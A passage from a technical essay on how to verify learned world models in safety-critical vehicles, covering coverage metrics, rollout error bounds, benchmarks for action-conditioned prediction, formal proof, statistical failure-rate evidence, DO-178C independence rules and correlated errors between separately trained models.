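Researchers have tried to fix this by measuring coverage of the neurons instead of the code. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) concludes that full MC/DC of the neurons is either trivial or intractable, depending on the function they apply. Neuron coverage, an easier measure introduced in 2017 with a tool called DeepXplore, counts how many neurons the tests activate. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes an experiment in which 25 random images of handwritten digits activated nearly all the neurons in a digit classifier but missed many of its mistakes.

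More elaborate versions have not clearly solved the problem. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapted MC/DC to neural networks. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tried a measure of this kind on 200 test sets of 1,000 images. Some of the images were adversarial, meaning that they had been altered to fool the network. Test sets with more of these images tended to have lower coverage (correlation -0.54). The experiment was small and used artificial failures, but it suggests that choosing tests for high coverage could mean choosing fewer of the inputs that cause errors. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) found that a later measure, NLC, does not qualify as a coverage criterion.

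The difficulty is that neurons have no assigned meaning. Each condition in the braking rule represents a fact about the vehicle or its surroundings, so a tester who switches it on and off tests a distinct situation. But nobody knows what situation, if any, a given neuron represents.

### How error grows along a rollout

The first thing to measure instead is how the error grows with the length of the rollout. Suppose that a one-step prediction from the true situation is never wrong by more than ε, and that the model multiplies any error already in its input by at most L. If e(k) is the largest possible error after k steps, then:

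e(k+1) = L × e(k) + ε

Starting from no error, the first three values are ε, ε(1 + L) and ε(1 + L + L²). Adding up the series gives:

e(k) = ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is exactly 1, the result is simply kε. For the delivery vehicle's 20-step rollout, small differences in L matter a great deal:

| L | Largest error after 20 steps if ε = 1 cm | ε needed to stay within half a metre |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 m | 2.5 cm |
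| 1.1 | 0.57 m | 0.87 cm |
| 1.2 | 1.87 m | 0.27 cm |

Three models with identical one-step accuracy could therefore produce very different rollouts. The formula gives a worst case, and in practice some errors cancel out. But it leaves out any error in the encoder's estimate of the starting position. If the encoder misplaces a pedestrian by 10 centimetres and L is 1.1, that mistake alone can add 67 centimetres by the end of the rollout. The maker should therefore measure the error at several rollout lengths, up to the longest one the vehicle uses.

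Prediction error should also be measured on quantities that matter for safety. In *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models*, Mao, Dai and colleagues (2024) warn that an error averaged over a whole image can hide a shift of a few pixels that means a collision. They measured errors in the positions of individual objects in two simple simulated tasks. In one set of results, a predictor that tracked objects had a horizontal error of 0.09 after 10 steps and 0.60 after 60, on a scale from 0 to 20. A conventional latent model's error hardly grew over the same range, but only because it was already about 7 at step 10.

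*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving models that generate video, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. Each model generated video of a vehicle commanded to follow a given path, and another network reconstructed the path the vehicle took in the video. Across 400 clips, the average distance between the two paths grew roughly linearly, by 1.06 metres per second for Vista and 0.53 for Epona. The formula gives this pattern when L is 1. With a limit of 1.8 metres, half the width of a US traffic lane, Vista was usable for 1.6 seconds and Epona for 3.2.

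The delivery vehicle predicts two seconds ahead, which is already too far for Vista. A limit of 1.8 metres is also far too loose for passing a pedestrian. But this method couldn't check a half-metre limit, because the network that reconstructs the path had an average error of 0.77 metres on real video.

### Parmar's perturbation experiment

Parmar tested how long one disturbed observation affects a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Parmar altered only the first observation, in the most damaging direction, and then divided the error at each step by the error in a network without memory that received a fresh disturbance at that step. A ratio above 1 means that the error carried in memory was the larger of the two. Averaged over 200 trials, the ratio was 2.26 at the first step, 1.01 at the second and 0.02 at the fifth.

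The 2.26 came from an untrained network, so it is weak evidence about trained world models, although Parmar treats it as evidence that world models are especially vulnerable to such attacks. The network's weights were small random numbers, which make almost any disturbance fade. A trained model has to remember where a pedestrian is for the whole rollout, and it might remember a wrong position for just as long.

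The other results are weaker still. A variant that adds randomness to the predictions started at 0.65. Parmar also tested a saved copy of DreamerV3, intended for debugging, on artificial observations. The ratio was about 0.03 in the paper's text and 0.009 in its chart. Parmar acknowledges that full-scale tests are still needed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that errors grow along a rollout, but the maker of the delivery vehicle could usefully repeat it with the trained model and real camera data.

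### Whether predictions respond to actions

Recorded drivers nearly always brake for pedestrians, so a model can predict recorded traffic accurately even if its predictions don't depend on whether the car brakes. Testers therefore need to change the action given to the model and check that the prediction changes correctly.

*ACT-Bench* (Arai, Ishihara and colleagues, 2024) tested the world models Vista and Terra on 2,286 combinations of a short driving clip and a path for the vehicle to follow, such as a left curve or a stop. Each model generated a 4.4-second video for every combination. A separate network, which recognised manoeuvres in real clips with 94% accuracy, identified what the vehicle did in each video. Vista carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 30.72% of cases and Terra, the team's own model, in 44.11%. In some videos, a command for the vehicle to stop also made the car ahead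 stop. A planner using such a model could therefore overestimate the danger of braking.

Oefinger and colleagues ran a similar test on their 400 clips. Vista followed 33% of commands and Epona 54%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Both did poorly on commands to start or stop, which is worrying because a prediction that ignores braking is one of the delivery vehicle's level A failures. Vista scored better for visual quality, so a maker who chose the more realistic-looking model would have chosen the one that followed fewer commands. Two models are too few to show how often visual quality and command-following diverge.

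Newer tests isolate the effect of the action more directly. *CtrlWAM* (2026) includes tests that replace the recorded actions in driving clips with modified ones, so the model can't succeed by continuing the scene as usual. *OnlyAct* (2026) compares how closely the predicted frames match the real ones under the commanded action and under other actions. The score is zero if the match is equally good in both cases, which means the model is ignoring the action. An assessor could ask for the score on braking alone.

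The prediction also has to change by the right amount when conditions change. In *VehDyn*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used a detailed physics simulator to create 10,080 combinations of vehicle, speed, manoeuvre, road grip, scene and light. Two clips could differ only in grip, for example, so the team could check whether a model lengthened the stopping distance on a slippery road as much as it should. They tested 12 video models and measured the simulator's own video in the same way for comparison.

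Ten of the 12 models came within 20% of the simulator's score for following the right path. For physical behaviour, such as the response to grip, the best model, DrivingWorld, reached 91.6% of the simulator's score, and nine of the 12 reached no more than 78%. In emergency braking, the typical speed error was 1.4 metres per second for DrivingWorld and 9.1 for the worst model. Measurement error probably explains part of DrivingWorld's figure, since the simulator's own video gave an error of 0.9.

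Epona's results show why a single score isn't enough. Epona was the best of the 12 at following the overall trend as conditions changed, but in about 60% of the frames its vehicle accelerated, braked or turned harder than the tyres' grip allowed. If the delivery vehicle's model made the same mistake on a wet road, its rollout could show the vehicle stopping short of a pedestrian it would actually hit.

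In robotics, too, video models can produce convincing footage but plan paths poorly. Oefinger and colleagues cite Target-Bench, a test of path planning for legged robots, on which the best video models scored only 0.341 out of 1.

### Rare scenes and the planner's choices

These driving tests mostly leave out the situations that lead to the vehicle's level A failures. ACT-Bench excludes clips in which an object ahead could affect the result, and VehDyn has no other traffic. Good scores on both would therefore be little evidence of how well the model predicts what happens when a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path.

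The maker needs separate results for each kind of dangerous scene. If 20 out of 10,000 test scenes contain a hidden pedestrian, a model that gets half of those wrong and everything else right is still 99.9% accurate overall. Some of the dangerous scenes could come from a test track, with dummies in place of people.

Even results for each scene can be too favourable, because the policy doesn't choose manoeuvres at random. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of world-model safety that planning can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose all three candidate manoeuvres would end in a collision, and the model fails to predict each collision one time in 100. If these errors are independent, there is almost a 3% chance that at least one manoeuvre looks safe, and the policy will tend to pick it. The maker should measure how often the model is wrong about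 the manoeuvres the policy actually selects.

Recordings alone can't supply that measurement, because the other road users in them don't react to the policy's actions. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) calls this weakness a "causal gap" and describes a shift towards tests in which the policy drives in a simulator that reacts to its actions.

### What formal proof can cover

A proof can cover every input in a defined set, while tests can only sample a few scenes. DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, allows a developer to use proof in place of some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and the developer must justify every assumption. If proof replaces the tests that would have revealed unused or unintended code, the developer must show in another way that the requirements are complete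 and the code contains nothing extra. This is again a problem for a world model, because it lacks low-level requirements.

The classic example for neural networks is the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues analysed 45 networks that imitate its look-up table. Each had 300 neurons, about 13,000 weights and five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. For most of the networks, they proved that the output is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. They also found inputs for which networks violated other properties.

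By 2025, verification tools such as α,β-CROWN could handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, but the proofs usually cover only small changes to the pixels of a single image. A large world model may have billions of weights, and a proof about a 20-step rollout has to follow the dynamics model through all 20 steps. Verifiers usually compute a range guaranteed to contain the true result, and that range tends to widen with each step until it is too wide to prove anything useful.

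The main obstacle to formal proof is describing the set of inputs, and larger and faster verifiers wouldn't remove it. The inputs to ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so an engineer can write down exactly what "directly ahead and approaching" means. Nobody can write a formula that defines the set of all camera images of a street in which a child is hidden behind a van. A latent state with physical meaning would help with the dynamics model, but the maker would still need evidence that the encoder assigns the right values.

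### Proof relative to a world model

Another approach uses the world model as part of the proof. Oefinger and colleagues cite December 2025 work by Geng and colleagues, who checked camera-based controllers against a deterministic world model by calculating which states the system could reach.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general three-part framework for such guarantees. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier can produce a complete proof or a limit on the probability of a violation. For the delivery vehicle, the specification might be that it never hits a person. The verifier would then have to show that the policy obeys this in every situation the model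 allows, though the policy itself could remain uninterpretable.

However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the delivery vehicle's model always predicts a clear road beyond a van, a verifier could correctly prove that passing at full speed is safe according to that model, and the vehicle could still hit a child. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people must be able to trust the world model, and say it should ideally be understandable. They rank world models from level 0 (no world model) to level 5 (the specification must hold in every possible world). A trained black-box simulator, like the one in the delivery vehicle, is level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model's account of causes and effects.

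They also suggest a way to deal with people, whose behaviour is hard to predict with a model that anyone can understand. The model can list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier then has to prove that the system is safe in every case. For example, the model could include the possibility that a child steps out from behind any van. The proof wouldn't depend on predicting whether a child is there, but the vehicle would have to slow down near every van.

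For a model that does make mistakes, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most p at each step, a policy that is provably safe over n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − p)^n

With p at one in 1,000, this guarantees about 98% for a single 20-step rollout. For an hour of driving, which has 36,000 steps, the guarantee is practically zero. The true figure could be much better, because many wrong predictions cause no harm. But guaranteeing aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, 10^-9 per hour, this way would require p to be no more than about 3 in 100 trillion. The proof can't provide evidence that p is that low, because p is one of its assumptions.

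## How many operating hours the statistical evidence would need

A proof that relies on a world model has to assume how often the model is wrong. The maker could try to measure this by running the vehicle and counting failures. In aviation, the required failure rates are too low to measure before approval, which is a large part of why assessors using DO-178C judge software by how engineers developed and checked it. Road vehicles have a looser benchmark and far more of them are in service, so direct measurement is more useful for them.

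### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is approximately:

P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−λn)

If the failure rate λ multiplied by the operating hours n equals 3, the chance of seeing no failures is just under 5%. So by the rule of three, an assessor who sees no failures in n hours can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n per hour, because a higher rate would have caused at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

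To support aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, 10^-9 per hour, a machine would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one machine about 340,000 years of running day and night, or 1,000 machines about 340 years. The limit is not excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years of flying.

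*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) discusses possible ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of running to appear.

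Another way is to run several differently written programs together and multiply their failure rates. If two programs fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, they should both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli show that if the true rate of joint failures were one in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see one. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. The maker of the delivery vehicle would face the same difficulty with two world models, especially if both learned from the same recordings.

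### Why a good process doesn't supply the missing number

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result for an assessor who starts with no opinion about the machine's reliability. After t0 hours without a failure, the assessor should put the chance of another t hours without one at t0/(t0 + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, for example, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. An assessor who wants much more confidence than this needs other evidence, such as the quality of the development process.

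However, a process needs its own track record. If a process has succeeded in all n previous projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no prior opinion. Ten successes out of ten give 92%. A world model maker with no previous projects would start at 50%.

DO-178C doesn't claim that good development practice implies a particular failure rate. It gives no guidance on models that predict software reliability because, in a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall their paraphrase of the previous edition's position, which was that the software must have a very low failure probability, that nobody can prove it does, and that "some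 other, insufficient method of certification" will be used instead. Some readers called this a caricature, while others used the same mathematics to defend the standard, arguing that it was right not to require something impossible. That defence is reasonable for flight software, which has decades of service history, but much weaker for a new kind of component.

### What driverless fleets have measured

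NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, estimates that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the 2025 rate. About 250 million miles would have been enough for the 2024 rate, so the required mileage rises as human driving gets safer.

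The test is also hard to pass, because a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of covering the distance without a death. If one person died, the fleet would need about 430 million miles in total to support the same claim.

The largest published record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, which reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Outside checks cover smaller samples. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund.

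| Source | Driverless miles | What the analysis counted | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| eWeek | 56 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% fewer |
| eWeek | 56 million | Pedestrian crashes | 92% fewer |
| TechSpot | About 50 million | Crashes (1.28 per million miles against 4.06) | 68% fewer |
| Waymo | Over 270 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | Over 270 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

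Waymo's mileage is almost exactly what the rule of three requires, but the last row combines deaths with serious injuries, so that row can't show whether the fleet has passed the test for deaths.

The evidence on serious crashes is stronger because they are more common. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports an earlier update in which Waymo had 45 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had. Together with the 94%, that implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 48. Chance could easily have lowered a count that small, but the upper 95% limit on the expected count is about eight, which would still be a reduction of more than 80% if the human benchmark is right.

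An aircraft maker can't collect evidence on this scale before approval, because it has only a few test aircraft and can't yet carry passengers. Where the law allows, a vehicle maker can start with a few vehicles in one district and expand as the record grows, but the people on those streets bear the risk while it collects the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a system might face a less strict requirement early in its operational life, but they see this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

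According to Alvarez, Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 270 million miles in about 16 months. A small maker with a hundred delivery vehicles, each driving eight hours a day at 30 kilometres an hour, would need about 50 years.

### What the mileage can support

The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate. Each software update can change that rate, so miles driven on earlier versions are weaker evidence about the new one.

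The operational design domain also has to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that engineers can't use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. Waymo's vehicles drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026). Results can also differ between cities within the domain, as the title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests. Waymo compares its vehicles with human drivers on surface streets, which is fairer than using a national rate that includes motorways. The delivery vehicle would need a stricter benchmark still, because it has no occupants who could be killed.

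Matching human drivers is also a much lower standard than aviation's. At 30 kilometres an hour, the human rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2 × 10^-7 per hour, or 200 times aviation's limit of 10^-9 per hour for one catastrophic failure condition. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the road figure covers deaths from every cause. A fleet with Waymo's weekly mileage, driving at that speed, would need about 270 years to gather enough hours to support a claim that it meets the aviation limit.

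A crash record describes the whole vehicle, so a good one doesn't show that the world model predicts well. Other parts of the vehicle may be preventing the model's errors from causing harm. Waymo calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and uses a separate method to decide whether its system is ready for the road.

### Parmar's limits for rollouts

Parmar's checklist includes limits that a maker could check much sooner. In safety-critical uses, the rate of constraint violations should be below 0.1%. Fewer than 1% of rollouts in service should exceed a chosen level of uncertainty without human review.

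Parmar doesn't define what the 0.1% is a percentage of. If it is the vehicle's choices of manoeuvre, which number 36,000 an hour, the limit allows 36 violations an hour. If it is hours of driving, the limit allows violations in one of every 1,000 hours. These readings differ by a factor of 36,000.

A violation need not cause harm. If the constraint is to stay 1.5 metres from pedestrians, passing at 1.4 metres would break it without hurting anyone. But at 36 violations an hour, a system would meet aviation's limit only if no more than one violation in 36 billion were catastrophic. The checklist doesn't require the maker to estimate what fraction of violations would be catastrophic.

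The uncertainty limit has a similar weakness. With three candidate manoeuvres per choice, the vehicle computes 108,000 rollouts an hour, so a 1% limit would allow 1,080 uncertain rollouts an hour that nobody reviews. The maker also chooses the threshold above which a rollout counts as uncertain, and could meet the limit by raising that threshold.

### From a system target to a limit on model error

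A more useful threshold for the model would be derived from the harm its errors could cause. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Pai expects regulators to give trained components a failure-rate target as well as an assurance level, whereas conventional software gets only an assurance level.

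For a network with fixed weights, the failure probability is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong:

P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of wrong(x) × P(x)

Here wrong(x) is 1 if the network gives the wrong answer to x and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is the probability that x occurs.

Losing the warning is a minor failure, with a limit of 10^-3 per flight hour. After dividing that limit among the possible causes and allowing for two signs per flight, Pai arrives at 2 × 10^-4 as the highest acceptable chance of missing a sign. The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign only if the network fails on seven or more images. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently, then:

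P(sign missed) = sum from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12−i)

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches 2 × 10^-4 when p is about 0.124, and Pai rounds this down to a requirement of 0.1. So a network that misses one image in ten could be part of a system that misses fewer than one sign in 5,000.

But consecutive images of a sign are nearly the same, so a network that misses the sign in one image will often miss it in the next. In the worst case, it would miss the sign in all 12 images together. The system would then miss one sign in ten, 500 times the target, even though the network met its requirement for single images. Pai accepts that the images aren't independent, and argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements but not for verifying them. The component still has to meet the target on realistic sequences. By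 the rule of three, showing that it does takes about 15,000 approaches to a sign without a miss.

The maker of the delivery vehicle could use the same approach for dangerous scenes. Suppose again that a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in 1,000 hours. To keep catastrophic failures in such scenes below 10^-9 per hour, the vehicle could fail in at most one scene in a million, and the maker would need 3 million test scenes without a failure. That is far less testing than 3 billion hours of driving, but still too much for a test track, so the maker would have to simulate most of the scenes. It would need even more scenes if, as in aviation, it couldn't count the scene's rarity toward the target.

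### A certificate from random samples

Levy and Perl propose to certify a network by sampling. An authority decides the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the certificate covers. The developer then takes images that the network classifies correctly, makes many slightly disturbed copies of each, and records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be converted to one, the distribution's tail gives an estimate of how often a disturbance would cause a mistake. The method averages these estimates over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

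It is a good idea to fix the acceptable failure rate publicly before testing, so that a maker can't adjust it to fit the results. The sampling method is less convincing for very rare failures. On a normal curve, an event with a probability of 10^-9 lies about six standard deviations from the mean. Ten thousand samples would usually all lie within about four, so they can't show whether the curve is accurate at six. In one check on a language model, the method estimated 94.44% robustness when the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is more than a million times larger than 10^-9.

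The margin for sampling error is even more demanding. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai also uses:

n ≥ ln(2/c) / (2m²)

Here n is the number of independent samples, m is the margin, and c is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside it. With a margin of 0.012 and c at one in 1,000, Pai needs 26,393 samples. With a margin of 10^-9 and c at one in 100, n is about 2.6 × 10^18. At a million images a second, that many samples would take 84,000 years. Levy and Perl describe an emergency braking system certified to 10^-9 per operating hour, but they give no test data or sample size. They also compare this hourly limit directly with a probability per disturbed image, although a camera produces many thousands of images an hour.

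The most serious problem for a world model is the choice of inputs. The braking example covers glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, but adding noise to a picture of an empty street will not produce a child behind a van. The method also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out any pedestrian the network misses in a clear picture. A certificate could therefore show that the network handles noise well while its probability of failure on real streets is high.

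Levy and Perl weight each type of disturbance by how often it is expected to occur in service, and they warn that the certificate is invalid if conditions change materially. But those weights are estimates. If dangerous scenes are ten times as common on the delivery route as the maker assumed, they will contribute ten times as many failures. Fleet mileage avoids this problem because the vehicles encounter each scene as often as it occurs on real streets.

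## Keeping verification independent of development

The people who test a world model decide which scenes to include, how common those scenes are and what counts as a correct prediction. If they also trained the model, their tests may repeat the mistakes they made in training. DO-178C guards against this by requiring independence for certain objectives, which means that the person who checks an item must not be the person who wrote it. The developer must also document this separation.

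### What the rule requires

| Level | All objectives | Objectives needing independence | Of these, verification | Of these, quality assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| B | 69 | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| C | 62 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The level B figures agree with Holloway and Graydon, who list 13 verification objectives that need independence at that level. Ten concern requirements, code and parameter data, and three concern how thoroughly the tests covered the code. At level C only quality assurance has to be independent, so DO-178C lets programmers verify their own code. The draft machine-learning standard also stops at level C. A maker who copied DO-178C's level C rule could let the training team verify its own model.

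Even at levels A and B, the rule requires only limited separation between the developer and the checker. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from the testing-tool vendor LDRA, summarises the official discussion paper on independence. The developer and the checker can work for the same company and the same manager, and a tool can replace the checker if it does an equivalent check. Somebody other than the programmer must write the tests based on low-level requirements, but the programmer may write those based on high-level requirements, because several people usually work on these together.

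That last exception is a problem for a world model, which has no low-level requirements. Read literally, the rule would let the model's developers write every test of its predictions. An assessor should ask that independent authors write those tests as well.

It is also unclear who counts as the creator of a model's weights. At levels A and B, someone other than the creator must verify parameter data such as a configuration table. The creator of a table is the person who filled it in, but a training algorithm sets the weights. The sensible reading is that everyone who chose the data, labels or training settings counts as a creator.

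Quality assurance staff check whether the team followed its plans, not whether the flap code is right, and they can require the team to correct what it did wrong. The aviation authority then reviews the developer's evidence itself, though in the United States the manufacturer's employees do part of the authority's work.

### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The FAA can authorise a manufacturer to check compliance on its behalf through an Organization Designation Authorization. AirInsight describes Boeing's authorized representatives, who judge the company's designs for the FAA, as Boeing employees with special permission to represent the agency's interests.

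After the 737 MAX crashes, several inquiries examined this arrangement. JATR wrote that with adequate FAA oversight "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety" (quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*). But the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's work on it independently. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that JATR also cited "undue pressures" on Boeing's delegated staff.

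The House committee found cases in which authorized representatives failed to pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. BJT reports that in some instances a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA, and the design did not change enough to address them. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing's delegation structure did not ensure that these representatives were adequately independent. The inspector general also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

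Independence failed in two ways. The FAA's own engineers had no stake in Boeing's schedule but lacked the information, and some of Boeing's representatives had it but did not pass it on. An assessor of a world model must have access to the maker's evidence and no stake in its schedule.

The FAA has since returned some of the work to Boeing. It took over the final approval of every new 737 MAX in 2019. From September 2025, FAA and Boeing inspectors did the approvals in alternate weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA restored Boeing's authority in July 2026 because the two groups' findings were similar. These approvals concern individual aircraft leaving the factory, so they tell us little about how Boeing's staff would judge a new design. But alternating inspectors and comparing their findings is an easy way to check whether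 insiders are more lenient than outsiders.

### What a second person adds

According to LDRA's summary, the purpose of independence is to stop a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. Suppose the flap requirement says "above 200 knots" and means indicated airspeed, the figure on the pilot's instrument. A programmer who takes it to mean true airspeed, which is higher at altitude, will write the wrong code. If the same programmer writes the test, the code will pass. A second person would have to make the same mistake for the error to survive:

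P(both misread) = P(first misreads) × P(second misreads, given that the first did)

If each person misreads one requirement in 20, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread only one requirement in 400. But the requirements that confuse one reader are likely to confuse another. If the second person repeats half of the first person's mistakes, both will misread one in 40.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of this assumption, an experiment with 27 programs. In multi-version programming, several versions of a program run together and the system uses the majority answer.

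Students at two universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, wrote programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program first passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

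Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the same case. Four students compared the cosines of the angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. The student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the same mistakes as others.

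These were small programs for a single problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The data also show that a second program is worth having. Averaged over all possible pairs, both programs failed on the same test about 13 times in a million, compared with about 700 for one program alone.

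### Separately trained models make the same mistakes

Cost used to limit multi-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with the method again. Whether one trained model can check another depends on how often the two make the same mistakes, which researchers have measured for language models.

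*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figure was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their makers and architectures differed, which is more worrying for anyone who wants a strong checker.

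Models' errors seem to overlap at least as much in more recent work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. That figure probably overstates the shared mistakes, because even two perfect forecasters will both be wrong when an unlikely event happens. Two world models that correctly gave a pedestrian a small chance of stepping out would likewise both be wrong if the pedestrian did so.

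None of these measurements involved world models. Driving companies that record their own footage may have less data in common than language-model companies, which all draw on the internet. But world models are increasingly first trained on public video, and a scene that is hard for one network, such as a child half hidden by a van, is likely to be hard for another. Until somebody measures how much the errors of driving models overlap, an assessor shouldn't assume that the overlap is small.

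### A separate team with the same blind spots

The maker of the delivery vehicle could appoint a separate test team tomorrow, and DO-178C's organisational rule would then be met. The purpose behind the rule might not be. In flight software, the second person brings a fresh reading of a written requirement. A tester of the world model mostly compares its predictions with data, and that data can contain the developers' mistakes in four ways:

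- **The same dataset.** If both teams draw on the same recordings, the test scenes will have the same shortage of pedestrians hidden by vans.
- **The same labels.** If the labelling instructions cover only visible people, a hidden child is missing from the correct answers, and a model that ignores the child gets full marks.
- **The same pretrained encoder.** The testers may use a network to label their recordings automatically. If it was built on the same encoder as the world model, it may miss the same people in dark clothes at dusk.
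- **The same cameras.** Low sun can hide a pedestrian from the model and from the person who labels the image.

Such overlap makes a model look better than it is. Suppose the world model misses 10 of 1,000 pedestrians and the automatic labeller also misses 10. If their mistakes were unrelated, the labeller would almost always detect the pedestrians the model missed, and the measured miss rate would be close to the true 1%. If both miss the same six pedestrians, the measured rate is only 0.4%, and the model would pass a limit of 0.5%.

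When Kim and colleagues used one language model to mark the answers of others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overstatement was often largest for models from the same company as the marking model.

The problem also exists while the robot or vehicle is running. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives the example of a robot whose safety layer uses the same camera as the model it supervises. If a pallet blocks the camera's view, the safety layer may confirm the model's mistake.

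### A procedure for the delivery vehicle

Four steps would give the maker most of what independence is meant to provide. Each removes some shared causes of error and leaves others.

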